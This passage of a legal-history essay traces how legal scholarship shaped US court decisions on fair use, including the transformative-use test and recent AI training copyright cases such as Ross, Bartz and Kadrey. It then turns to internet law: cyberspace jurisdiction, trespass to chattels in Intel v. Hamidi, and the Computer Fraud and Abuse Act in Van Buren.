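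This reasoning could have helped Sony, since nobody in 1982 could sell individual licences to millions of viewers. But the justices who cited Gordon in *Sony v. Universal* (1984) were the dissenters, who would have held home taping unlawful and described fair use as a kind of subsidy from the first author to the second. The majority held that taping a programme to watch later was fair because it was noncommercial, and added in a dictum that every commercial use was presumptively unfair.

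A year later the theory appeared in a majority opinion, *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). *The Nation*, a political magazine, had obtained former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and printed the most newsworthy passages before *Time* could run an extract it had agreed to pay for. *Time* then cancelled the deal. The Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation* and called the effect on the market "undoubtedly the single most important" factor. It cited Gordon for the economists' view that fair use should apply only where the market fails or the copyright owner would charge almost nothing.

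Gordon's influence on the result was probably small. The Court credited its sentence about the most important factor to Melville Nimmer's copyright treatise and cited the economists in a footnote. A magazine that used a leaked manuscript to scoop a paying rival would have had a weak fair use defence under almost any theory. But Gordon's article gave the justices a general reason to treat fair use as a rare exception, and Netanel regards it as the origin of the market-centred approach that followed. Gordon later distanced herself from that approach and stressed copyright's non-monetary values.

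Under this approach, fair use shrinks as licences become easier to buy. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court in New York held that an oil company could not freely photocopy journal articles for its scientists, partly because publishers had by then set up a clearing house that sold permission.

### Leval's article and its first uses

Leval had been the trial judge in the Texaco case. Before that, he had refused to block two biographies that quoted their subjects' writings, one of the novelist J. D. Salinger and one of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. The appeals court rejected his reasoning both times. His article *Toward a Fair Use Standard*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1990, was partly a response to those two rulings.

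Leval started from the purpose of copyright, which is to encourage new work for the public's benefit. Copying serves that purpose when the copier uses the original as raw material for something new rather than just repackaging it. His examples of transformative uses included criticising a work, exposing its author's character, proving a fact and parody. A biographer who quotes a politician's letter to prove that he lied has a good claim to fair use, but a publisher who prints the same letter because it is well written does not.

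Part of the idea had already appeared in *Sony*. The dissenters there distinguished "productive" uses, which add something for the public, from ordinary ones, and the majority replied that the distinction could help but not settle a case. Leval also wrote that a use must be productive, but he defined what that meant and gave it a memorable name, "transformative." He also argued that courts should consider whether a use is transformative first.

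Within a year, Judge Constance Baker Motley, who sat on the same court as Leval, used the word "transformative" in *Basic Books v. Kinko's* (1991). Publishers had sued Kinko's, a chain of copy shops, for binding chapters from their books into packets for university courses. Motley cited Leval's article, found that Kinko's had only repackaged the chapters, and ruled against the company, which was the first defendant to face the test.

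The Supreme Court adopted the test in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a crude parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The appeals court ruled against the group, relying on the dictum in *Sony* about commercial uses. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision and sent the case back for more evidence about the market. Justice David Souter's opinion cites Leval's article repeatedly, and its central passage follows the article closely.

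| Point | Leval's article (1990) | *Campbell* (1994) |
|---|---|---|
| The question to ask | "whether, and to what extent, the challenged use is transformative" | "whether and to what extent the new work is 'transformative'" |
| What is not enough | Work that "merely repackages or republishes the original" | Work that merely "supersede[s] the objects" of the original |
| A different use | "in a different manner or for a different purpose" | "with a further purpose or different character" |
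| What the copier adds | "new information, new aesthetics, new insights and understandings" | "new expression, meaning, or message" |

The phrase about superseding the objects of a work comes from Story in 1841, and Leval had quoted it too. Souter also wrote that the more transformative a work is, the less other factors such as commercialism should count against it. He rejected the presumption against commercial uses and the ranking of the market factor above the others, but he presented both changes as a reading of the earlier cases.

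This is adoption in the strict sense, and it is better documented than any example in the history of privacy or products liability. It is less clear whether Leval's article changed the outcome. Congress had listed "criticism" and "comment" in section 107 as examples of fair use, and a parody comments on its target, so the Court could have corrected the appeals court by citing those two words. The article contributed more to later cases that did not involve criticism.

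### How far the test spread

In 2008 Barton Beebe, a law professor, published the first large count of fair use opinions. He studied 306 federal opinions from 1978 to 2005 that made substantial use of the four factors, and concluded that scholars had exaggerated the importance of Leval's test. After *Campbell*, more than 40% of trial court opinions and almost 20% of appeals court opinions did not mention the test. Some judges kept applying rules that the Supreme Court had just discarded. In a 2003 case about Elvis Presley footage, one appeals court invoked the *Sony* presumption, the *Harper & Row* ranking and *Campbell* in three consecutive sentences.

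Netanel obtained Beebe's database, added 79 opinions from 2006 to 2010, and reached a different conclusion. Part of the difference comes from the later years and part from coding. Beebe apparently counted an opinion only if the judge used the word "transformative". Netanel also counted opinions in which the judge quoted the definition in *Campbell* but stopped before that word, asked whether the copier had a different expressive purpose, or identified a use, such as parody, that Leval had named. He also reported results under the narrower measure, so readers can compare the two.

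| Period | Opinions that used the idea, by Netanel's coding | Opinions that expressly considered whether the use was "transformative" |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 73.9% | 60.9% |
| 2001–2005 | 77.8% | 69.8% |
| 2006–2010 | 87.2% | 71.8% |

Both measures trace Leval's influence imperfectly. Beebe's misses judges who applied the test in other words, while Netanel's includes judges who favoured a parody because it was a parody, as some courts had done before 1990. Both measures rise, so the test did spread, but Beebe's narrower figures are safer evidence that the spread came from Leval and *Campbell*.

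The increase came from trial courts. Appeals courts had adopted the test almost at once. In the first six years after *Campbell*, 19 of their 20 opinions used it, as did 15 of 16 in 2006–2010. The numbers are small, and Netanel concedes that the trend could be due to chance. The rise since the late 1990s is statistically significant by his measure, but the rise after 2005 alone is not.

Later counts support him. Asay, Sloan and Sobczak (2020) examined 441 opinions from 1991 to 2017 in *Is Transformative Use Eating the World?* and concluded that it is. Beebe also extended his own count to 2019. By then, a lawyer could argue the test without having read Leval. Many of the judges in Netanel's data took it from *Campbell*, sometimes by copying the key sentence. The first court to adopt the idea became the authority for it, as also happened with tort rules that spread from state to state.

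### Whether the label decides cases

Judges who call a use transformative nearly always find it fair. They did so in 40 of 42 such opinions in Beebe's data and in 20 of 22 in Netanel's data for 2006–2010. When judges called a use commercial between 1995 and 2010, copyright owners won 90.3% of the time if the use was not clearly transformative and 12.5% of the time if it was.

These figures could mean that judges first decide whether a use is transformative and then rule accordingly, or that they decide who should win and then attach the label. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar who coded more than 220 trial court cases, suspected the latter. Beebe had found that judges rejected the defence in 140 of the 141 opinions that held that the market factor weighed against fair use. Sag thought this correlation was suspiciously strong.

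Sag therefore looked for facts that a litigant could know before a judge characterised the use. Defendants did better if they had put a creative work to an informational use or an informational work to a creative use, and if they had copied only part of it. They did worse if they had placed the work in a commercial product without adding labour or creativity of their own. They also did better when the plaintiff was a person rather than a corporation, a distinction unrelated to the four factors.

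Netanel's finding that only 8.86% of opinions in 2006–2010 even acknowledged the presumption that commercial copying harms the market weakens Sag's suggestion that judges called uses transformative to avoid that presumption. Sag's facts are also more consistent with Leval's test than they appear. Putting a creative work to an informational use is close to what Leval meant by a different purpose, so a judge who applied his test honestly would produce the pattern Sag found.

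The test also changes which evidence counts. Under *Harper & Row*, an owner could point to licence fees the defendant might have paid. Under the later cases, those fees no longer count, because an owner has no right to control the market for transformative uses. Among the opinions in Netanel's data for 2006–2010 that found a clearly transformative use and addressed the market, 84.21% found no harm to it. A judge could still call a use transformative in bad faith, but would then no longer have to justify disregarding the lost fees. In many easy cases, judges probably apply the label after they have already decided, but it probably has some effect on the decision where the copying is complete, commercial and new.

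### Search engines, Google Books and *Warhol*

Search engines, the first big example, copy whole works for profit without criticising or altering them. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), the federal appeals court for the western states let a search engine show small versions of a photographer's pictures because the small versions helped people find things and did not serve as art. It ruled the same way for Google in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007). Another appeals court allowed a database of student essays that software used to detect plagiarism.

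Courts could rely on *Campbell* for these rulings because "transformative" has two meanings. A use can be transformative because it changes the content, as 2 Live Crew's song did, or because it copies the content unchanged for a different purpose. To separate the two, the law professor Pamela Samuelson proposed the term "orthogonal" for copying a whole work for a very different purpose. Courts kept using "transformative" for both, and applied it to the main use in all five opinions on search and detection tools in Netanel's data for 2006–2010.

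Leval, by then an appeals judge, applied his own idea to the largest of these projects. Google had scanned millions of library books without permission so that people could search the text and see short extracts. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), he wrote for a unanimous panel that this was fair use, because Google's purpose was to give information about the books and the extracts were too short and scattered to replace them. He also warned courts not to take the word "transformative" too literally, since it was only a shorthand.

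Google would probably have lost under *Harper & Row* as courts read it in the 1980s, because it was a commercial company that had copied entire books and could have asked to pay. The search cases are therefore the best argument that Leval's influence was decisive. *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), decided two years before *Campbell*, is the counter-example. Accolade, a games company, had copied Sega's code in full to learn how to make its cartridges work on Sega's console. The appeals court called the copying fair because there was no other way to reach the functional parts, which copyright does not protect. Judges who wanted to accommodate a useful technology might have built on that decision instead, but it would have given them a narrower rule, since Google did not need to scan novels to make anything compatible.

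By then the test had prominent critics. Asay and colleagues quote the Nimmer treatise's complaint that the pendulum had "swung too far" and Judge Frank Easterbrook's 2014 objection that the test threatened a copyright owner's right to control adaptations. A film of a novel, for example, adds new expression and often a new message. If that were enough for fair use, studios could film novels without buying the rights. Asay and colleagues argued instead that courts should rely on the test even more.

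The Supreme Court narrowed the transformative use test in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had made a series of coloured portraits from Lynn Goldsmith's 1981 photograph of the musician Prince. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the picture a new meaning, as *Campbell* seemed to require. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that a new meaning was not enough by itself. Because Goldsmith also sold pictures of Prince to magazines, the two uses had much the same purpose, and the foundation needed a further justification for copying.

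The Court cut back the part of the test furthest from Leval's wording, Souter's phrase "meaning, or message." Leval's requirement of a different purpose survived and became more important. The majority shared the critics' worry about adaptations, but this is weak evidence that the critics persuaded it, because the right to control adaptations is in the Copyright Act and Goldsmith's lawyers had every reason to rely on it.

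### AI training

Developers copy huge numbers of copyrighted works to train AI systems. They compare this to the copying in the search cases, because the systems use the works to learn patterns and do not publish them. Copyright owners reply that the systems' output competes with what they sell. The first case to reach an appeals court concerned a legal search engine.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of judgments whose editors write headnotes summarising each point of law in an opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted software that would answer plain-language questions with passages from judgments. To train it, Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". They took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes. Ross's users never saw the headnotes. Ross closed in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit.

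In September 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in the District of Delaware, left the question of fair use to a jury. *Reuters v. ROSS*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's note on the ruling, reports that he thought Ross's copying would be transformative if its software had only studied the headnotes' language to learn how to find quotations. In February 2025 he changed his mind, explaining that "wisdom does not always find me," and ruled that the copying was neither transformative nor fair because Ross had used the headnotes to build a competitor.

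Both rulings came after *Warhol*. According to Debevoise's *An Early Win for Copyright Owners in AI Cases* (2025), another law firm's analysis, neither the law nor the facts had changed between them, and Bibas had simply studied the material more closely. He thus reached nearly opposite answers within seventeen months while applying the same test to the same facts. That supports Sag's doubts about the label more vividly than his statistics do, though it is only one case.

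A three-judge panel of the appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the result in September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the court accepted that using headnotes in training was arguably a little different from showing them to lawyers. But both companies ultimately used them to help people find law, so the copying was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross hoped its customers would leave Westlaw, whereas Google's book search could send readers to buy the books. The court also wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying", and Ross did not need the headnotes because it could have written its questions from about ten million free judgments.

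A group of copyright professors had tried to influence that decision directly by filing an amicus brief for Ross, as one participant disclosed in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits. Ross lost, but the court still applied Leval's question about purpose, in the stricter form that *Warhol* had given it. In April 2026, the same appeals court had found that a website's verbatim publication of privately written building standards that had become law was probably fair use, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

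In June 2025, two trial judges in California ruled on systems that, unlike Ross's software, generate their own text. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was highly transformative and a fair use, and that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use. He held that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after the ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors in *Kadrey v. Meta*. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a summary on a website for authors, reports that he also found the training highly transformative, and that the authors had no evidence of market harm.

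| Ruling | Was the use transformative? | Effect on the market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross*, trial court, 2023 | Possibly | For the jury | No decision |
| *Ross*, trial court, 2025 | No | Harm to Westlaw and to a possible market for training data | Not fair |
| *Bartz*, June 2025 | Yes | New competing books do not count | Training fair; pirated library not |
| *Kadrey*, June 2025 | Yes | New competing books could count, but no evidence | Fair |
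| *Ross*, appeals court, 2026 | Minimally, at best | Ross was building a substitute | Not fair |

### Market dilution and the return of Gordon's question

Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about market dilution, the harm that large numbers of AI-written works might do to human authors even if those works copy no one's text. Suppose a romance novelist sells 5,000 copies a year. A model trained on her books and thousands of others then lets people produce romances for almost nothing, and her sales fall to 4,000, although no one has pirated or imitated her novels.

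Alsup thought this was no more a copyright injury than the competition that results from teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a child cannot produce millions of books. He thought dilution would often defeat fair use if authors proved it, even where the training was highly transformative. If other courts agree, a finding that a use is transformative, in Leval's term, will no longer settle the question of market harm, and it will have much less influence on outcomes than Netanel measured.

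Dilution has no scholarly source as clear as Leval's article was for *Campbell*. The US Copyright Office had endorsed a similar argument in a report the month before. An older basis is *Harper & Row*, where the Court said that owners need only show that harm would follow if the defendant's kind of copying "should become widespread". The decision also called the market factor the most important one. That description seemed obsolete in 2011, but Chhabria quoted it, and so did Bibas in 2025, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out.

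The AI training cases have also revived Gordon's question about licences. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. If such a market exists, the case for excusing Ross is weak on Gordon's theory, because Ross could have paid for a licence. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licence fees for training. Critics usually object that counting these fees is circular, because developers have to pay for a licence only if the use is not already fair. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised Bibas on this point. He also complained that Bibas had not explained how Ross differed from plagiarism detectors and digitised libraries, which had won on fair use. The appeals court later answered part of that complaint when it distinguished Google Books.

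Rights-holders now argue that a market for licensing works to AI developers exists. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them, filed a brief in October in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI. It lists licences that news agencies, newspapers and record companies have sold to AI developers, and argues that a transformative purpose would not settle the case even without such a market. The Alliance's lawyers want judges to follow Leval less, and they cite two studies of how far judges had followed him, Netanel's and a later one by Jiarui Liu, where they argue that *Warhol* undermined the older decisions. They also cite three professors' comments on a draft of the American Law Institute's disputed copyright Restatement.

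No appeals court has yet ruled on a model that generates text. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked Chhabria in June 2026 for permission to appeal, arguing that judges had already divided on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that in October a judge hearing music publishers' claims against Anthropic called the company's fair use arguments "slippery". Commentators disagree about *Ross*. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) states the Copyright Alliance's reading in its title. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group that supports wide access to research, calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. The facts favour a narrow reading, because Ross set out to replace the product it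 had copied from. A chatbot trained on a novel has many uses besides replacing that novel, and a court will have to decide which use counts as its purpose.

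## Internet law: scholars who narrowed old rules and a proposal courts ignored

In the mid-1990s, law professors were arguing about whether the internet needed its own law. Courts ignored the boldest proposal, which was to treat cyberspace as a separate jurisdiction. Scholars had more success when they asked judges not to stretch existing law, first an old tort about interfering with other people's goods and then a federal statute on hacking.

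### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, an appeals judge and former professor, told a Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace that there was no such subject. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) recalled a dean who was proud that his law school offered no course on the law of the horse. Many cases deal with horse sales, horse races or people kicked by horses, but Easterbrook argued that a student who read every kicking case would still not understand tort law. Even a future horse trader would do better to study torts, property and commercial law in general. He thought the same was true of computers. He added that lawyers' beliefs about technology were very likely to be false, and that his own knowledge would be out of date in five years, if not five months. He advised getting intellectual property law right first and then applying it to networks.

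Easterbrook recommended doing "by and large, nothing", but he also made several proposals. He wanted to auction domain names. He also wanted every file to carry its own copying terms, so that computers could agree on a price and pay it automatically, which would have removed much of Gordon's reason for fair use. He regarded a seller's standard terms as part of the product, like the size of a computer's disk. As a judge, he was able to put that idea into law in June 1996, when he wrote the opinion in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which held a buyer to licence terms packed inside a box of software for much the same reason.

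Lawrence Lessig's *The Law of the Horse* (1999) summed up Easterbrook's message as "Go home" and tried to answer it. Lessig argued that cyberspace shows that law in general is only one of the things that control behaviour, along with social norms, prices and the design of the surroundings. Online, that design is software. Unlike a shopkeeper, a website cannot tell that a customer who wants pornography is a child unless someone builds a way to check ages, so a legislature may achieve more by regulating the software than by threatening the seller.

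Easterbrook was mostly right that judges would apply general law to the internet case by case. Lessig wrote his essay more for scholars and legislators, and it did not give judges a rule for deciding a lawsuit. But his distinction between controlling people with software and controlling them with written rules mattered in court, because the main dispute over the hacking statute was about that distinction.

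### A separate jurisdiction for cyberspace

Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law and Borders*, went much further than Lessig. They argued that law based on territory depends on a link between a place and the people affected by what happens there, and that the internet had broken this link. If Brazilians can open a website in Belgium, it affects them as much as one in Brazil does. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed the right to regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans could reach it. By that reasoning, they wrote, Singapore and Iraq could regulate American companies' sites, and everyone online would have to obey every country's law at once.

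They proposed treating cyberspace as a distinct place, with a border made of screens and passwords. The people who ran and used each part of it would make its rules. Ordinary courts would defer to those rules under comity, the doctrine by which one country's courts respect the laws and judgments of another. Governments already deferred in a similar way when they let churches, clubs and stock exchanges run their own affairs. Courts would not defer to rules that fundamentally harmed the vital interests of outsiders.

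Courts instead asked whether the defendant had enough contact with a state to make a lawsuit there fair, as they already did for companies that sold by post or telephone. In *Zippo v. Zippo Dot Com* (1997), a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania let the maker of Zippo lighters sue a Californian news service there because the service had about 3,000 paying subscribers in the state. Just posting a page that Pennsylvanians could read would not have been enough. The same year, a Minnesota appeal court let the state's attorney general sue over advertisements for an online betting service. Also in 1997, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against online indecency, relying on the First Amendment and not on any independence of cyberspace.

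Johnson and Post's proposal would have been hard for a judge to use even if she agreed with it. Comity means deferring to a legislature's statute or a court's judgment, and cyberspace had neither a legislature nor courts. The exception for vital interests did not help, because Minnesota considered keeping its residents from illegal gambling a vital interest and the betting service presumably disagreed. The defendants, their computers and their money were also all physically located in some state or country. A Minnesota judge had a state statute to apply and no authority to set it aside in favour of the customs of people who ran websites.

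In *Against Cyberanarchy*, Goldsmith argued against writers he called "regulation skeptics". He said that online deals across borders were not very different from offline ones, for which courts had long had rules on whose law applies. Courts did apply those rules online, but they were already doing so, so he gets little credit for the result. Holland, in *The Failure of the Rule of Law in Cyberspace*, calls the exchange between Johnson, Post and Goldsmith "highly influential", though it seems to have influenced mainly other scholars.

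Part of Johnson and Post's idea came about through contract law, without requiring judges to treat the internet as a separate jurisdiction. They had pointed out that site operators could impose rules on users by agreement, and courts often enforce such agreements. Since 1999, people who register most kinds of domain name have also had to accept a private procedure for trademark disputes.

### An old tort against spam and robots

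The idea of cyberspace as a place also reached the courts through property law, when companies began to argue that unwanted visitors were trespassing on their computers. A computer is a chattel, or movable property, and trespass to chattels covers interference with someone's goods that falls short of taking or ruining them. Prosser called it the "little brother of conversion", the tort that makes a defendant pay an item's full value.

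Liability for interfering with goods is narrower than liability for entering land. Someone who walks across a stranger's lawn is liable even if the grass is unharmed, but someone who sits in a stranger's car without damaging it generally is not. Under section 218 of the second Restatement of Torts, the defendant must dispossess the owner, impair the thing's condition, quality or value, deprive the owner of its use for a substantial time, or harm some related legal interest. The drafters thought the owner's right to use reasonable force was enough protection against a harmless meddler.

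The tort had become rare by the 1990s, when lawyers began using it against automated calls and messages. The Supreme Court of California reviewed the cases in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). In *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), a dialling program had searched for a telephone company's access codes and kept some subscribers from getting a line. In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), a federal judge in Ohio applied the tort to spam that took up an internet provider's disk space and processing power. He also counted as harm the goodwill CompuServe lost when the spam annoyed its customers. America Online won similar cases, including one against a business it accused of sending more than 92 million messages in seven months.

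*eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) extended the tort to copying. Bidder's Edge ran a site that let shoppers compare auctions, and its software visited eBay about 100,000 times a day to collect the listings. These visits made up between 1 and 2 percent of the requests eBay received. The judge rejected eBay's comparison to sending 100,000 robots into a competitor's shop to check the prices. He did not think the existing load justified an injunction, but he granted one because other companies might do the same and together they could slow eBay's site down.

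A New York judge soon followed *eBay*, even though the plaintiff could not measure any burden on its computers. In 2001 a magistrate judge in California read *eBay* to mean that merely using another company's computer was trespass. In five years, courts had gone from requiring actual harm, such as jammed telephone lines, to accepting harm that imitators might cause, and then to requiring no harm at all. One judge, in *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com* (2000), refused to find a trespass where the copying was slight and there was no sign of imitators.

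Several law professors also objected. In *The Trouble with Trespass* (2000), Dan Burk argued that the *CompuServe* judge had separated the tort from its basis in possession by counting lost goodwill as damage to a computer. Dan Hunter warned of an "anticommons", where so many owners can refuse access that nobody can use the network freely. If a university banned jokes from its email system, he wrote, anyone who emailed a cartoon to a professor there would be a trespasser.

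### *Intel v. Hamidi*

Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails over 21 months to as many as 35,000 Intel employees, criticising how the company treated its workers. He got the addresses from a floppy disk that someone sent him anonymously. He did not breach any security to send the emails, though he switched computers to evade Intel's attempts to block them, and he took people off his list when they asked. Intel could not show that the emails had slowed its computers. It complained that employees had wasted time reading them and its staff had wasted time trying to stop them. The trial court ordered Hamidi to stop, and an appeal court upheld the order.

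The Supreme Court of California reversed by four votes to three. Writing for the majority, Justice Kathryn Werdegar based her account of existing law mainly on the Restatement, Prosser's treatise and earlier California cases, all of which required actual harm. She then used Burk's article to reject Intel's claim that lost working time was such a harm. She borrowed his phrase "impairment by content" for the theory that an upsetting message damages the machine that carries it, and quoted his remark that employees are not chattels. In her view, Intel was complaining about what the emails said, which no more injured its computers than an unpleasant letter injures a mailbox.

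Werdegar next asked whether the court should change the law. Richard Epstein, a University of Chicago professor writing an amicus brief for several industry groups, wanted it to give servers the same protection as land. He predicted that owners would still let in most traffic because they benefit from it, and that anyone they shut out could negotiate for permission. Mark Lemley, writing for a group of professors of intellectual property and computer law, replied that hundreds of millions of users would then need consent from everyone they wrote to and everyone whose server carried the message. Werdegar also quoted Lessig, who thought Epstein had ignored the value of an open network to its users, including eBay.

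She said she reported all this "only to note its existence and contours, not to attempt its resolution", but added that it would be rash to create a new property right while the controversy was unresolved. Lemley's side therefore only had to show that serious people disagreed with Epstein for the old rule to stay in place, which is easier than persuading a court to adopt something new.

Epstein's comparison with land also had a more technical weakness. In California, an electronic signal that crosses someone's land is a trespass only if it does physical damage, so Intel would have lost even if the court had treated its servers as land.

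Justice Joyce Kennard joined the majority and wrote a short concurrence that cited no scholarship. She based it on her own example of calls to a mobile phone owned by someone other than the person who answers it.

The dissenters also used scholarship. Justice Janice Rogers Brown agreed with Epstein that the majority was penalising Intel for buying enough capacity to avoid a crash. She calculated that deleting 200,000 messages at six seconds each would take about 333 hours. She also found an example in the Restatement that helped Intel, in which a person who uses someone else's toothbrush ruins it for the owner without damaging it. Justice Richard Mosk relied on the same section of the Restatement and on a newer treatise in which Dan Dobbs noted that courts were already using the tort against unsolicited email. Mosk called the professors' fears about communication misplaced, because Intel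 had told Hamidi to stop and most people who send email have received no such warning.

Burk's article probably influenced the court more than either brief did, since the majority used his reasoning and some of his wording in its holding. There is less reason to think the article decided the case, because the Restatement already required harm, the *Ticketmaster* judge had insisted on it in 2000, and the dissenting judge in the appeal court had made a similar point about the content of messages. But the vote was four to three, so even a small influence could have changed the result.

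In 2022, a California appeal court followed *Hamidi* in a case about copied computer files that held people's legal and medical information. Presiding Justice Manella's opinion applied *Hamidi*'s rule that the tort requires an injury to property. According to a summary by the law firm Severson, the plaintiffs had no valid claim because the files still worked as before. The professors had been defending emails and links, but their rule also left the victims of a hack without this claim.

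### "Exceeds authorized access"

Hackers can also be prosecuted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in the 1980s. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by using a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". A person exceeds authorized access by using permitted access to obtain information that he "is not entitled so to obtain". The Act covers practically anything with a microchip and any kind of information, so whether someone has violated it depends almost entirely on what counts as authorization.

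In a 2003 article, *Cybercrime's Scope*, Orin Kerr, a law professor who has worked on cases under the Act for both prosecutors and defendants, distinguished two kinds of limits on access to a computer. A code-based limit is a technical barrier, such as a password. A contract-based limit is a written or spoken rule, such as a website's terms of use, whether or not it forms a real contract. Everyone agreed that getting around a code-based limit was a crime, but Kerr argued that breaking a contract-based limit should not be.

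In 2008 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who, with others, had invented a teenage boy on the social network MySpace. The fictional boy befriended a 13-year-old girl and then turned on her, and the girl killed herself. Missouri prosecutors could find no crime to charge. The federal prosecutors argued that the fake profile broke MySpace's terms of use, so every use of it was unauthorized access. Kerr joined the defence without pay. The jury convicted Drew of misdemeanours, but the trial judge threw the case out in 2009 because reading the Act to cover terms of use would make it too vague to be valid.

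During that case, Kerr posted new terms of use for The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog he wrote for. The terms banned, among others, anyone who had ever visited Alaska. If the prosecutors were right, those people would be committing a federal crime by reading the blog.

Appeals courts disagreed about the Act for about a decade. In 2010, the court covering Georgia, Florida and Alabama upheld the conviction of a government employee who had looked up personal records for reasons unrelated to his work. The court for the western states took the narrow view in 2012, and the one in New York did the same in 2015, in the case of a policeman who had looked up a woman in a police database for no official reason.

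For example, an employee of a small travel agency might have a free account on a hotel booking site whose terms forbid commercial use, and her boss might ask her to note down the site's prices.

| What she does | If written rules count | If only technical barriers count | After *Van Buren* (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in and copies prices that any account holder may see, for her boss | Crime | No crime | No crime |
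| Opens a page that the terms put off limits to free accounts, though nothing blocks her | Crime | No crime | Not settled |
| Guesses a hotel manager's password to see wholesale rates | Crime | Crime | Crime |

Under the narrow view, the site can still close her account in the first case and perhaps sue her for breach of contract. Under the broad view, she might commit a second crime at the same time if her employer's rules allowed her to use the office computer only to serve customers.

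### *Van Buren*

The Supreme Court took up the question in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant. A man working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database, and he did. Van Buren had a valid password, but he had been trained to use the database only for police work. In June 2021 the Court ruled for him by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), explains that a person who may obtain information for some purposes does not violate the Act by obtaining it for another.

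*Congratulations to Orin Kerr, Cited 4 Times in Today's Supreme Court Majority Opinion* (2021) appeared on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog to which Kerr contributes. The count is correct, but it overstates Kerr's part in the Court's reasoning.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion rests mostly on the word "so" in the phrase about being entitled "so to obtain" information. She read it as referring to the method just mentioned, using a computer that one is allowed to use. Van Buren was entitled to get licence records that way, and his reason for doing it did not matter. Kerr had not made this argument. Kerr (2020), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, had told the Court that the text of the Act was "entirely unilluminating" and its definition largely circular. He wanted the justices to decide by asking what people generally regard as trespass on a computer. Barrett reached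 the result he wanted by relying on the text, which he had thought could not settle the case.

Barrett came closer to Kerr on how the Act fits together. Kerr pointed out that in the 1980s a user dialled into a single machine with a modem, so it was easy to tell getting in from what happened afterwards. With cloud services and phones that are always connected, nobody can draw that line reliably, and he concluded that both phrases in the Act should use the same test. Barrett also applied one test to both, asking whether the gates were up or down, first for the computer and then for the files inside it. But she credited that reading to Van Buren, whose lead lawyer was Jeffrey Fisher of Stanford Law School's litigation clinic, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *No. 19-783*.

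In a footnote citing Kerr's brief, Barrett left open his question of whether written terms alone can bar access to a computer. She used his 2003 article for the history of computer crime law. She also cited the brief, with several others, for the point that the government's reading would turn millions of ordinary people into criminals. Kerr had offered himself as an example, because he had listed his home town on Facebook as Sealand, a wartime gun platform in the North Sea, although the site requires accurate personal information. The Knight First Amendment Institute had warned that the broad reading could make criminals of journalists and researchers who break a platform's terms to investigate it. Barrett took these consequences seriously but described them as "extra icing on a cake already frosted", meaning that they added support to a conclusion she had already reached.

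Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that a person is entitled to use something only in the circumstances for which he has permission. A valet, for example, may drive a customer's car to a parking space but not take it out for fun. Thomas cited the Restatement's rule on land, under which a visitor who ignores the conditions of his invitation is a trespasser. Epstein had urged a similar comparison on California's judges eighteen years earlier, and it failed both times. Thomas also rejected the objection that his reading would make millions of people criminals by accident, because plenty of federal statutes already cover trivial conduct.

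In 2022 the appeals court for the western states applied Barrett's idea of gates to copying from public websites. It held that a company collecting public profiles from LinkedIn probably did not violate the Act, because a page open to everybody has no gate. That year the Justice Department also told its prosecutors not to bring charges merely for breaking a website's terms of use. That policy protects the travel agent in the unsettled second case, but a later administration could withdraw it.

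### Scholar or advocate

Kerr's work on the Act alternated between court cases and law review articles. In a blog post, *Amicus Brief in Van Buren*, Kerr (2020) wrote that he had been "writing, blogging, and litigating" about it for more than twenty years, so he began before his 2003 article. A year after the judge threw out Drew's conviction on vagueness grounds, Kerr published an article on vagueness and the Act. His 2020 brief to the Supreme Court cites three of his own articles to support his argument, and no other professor's article on computer crime.

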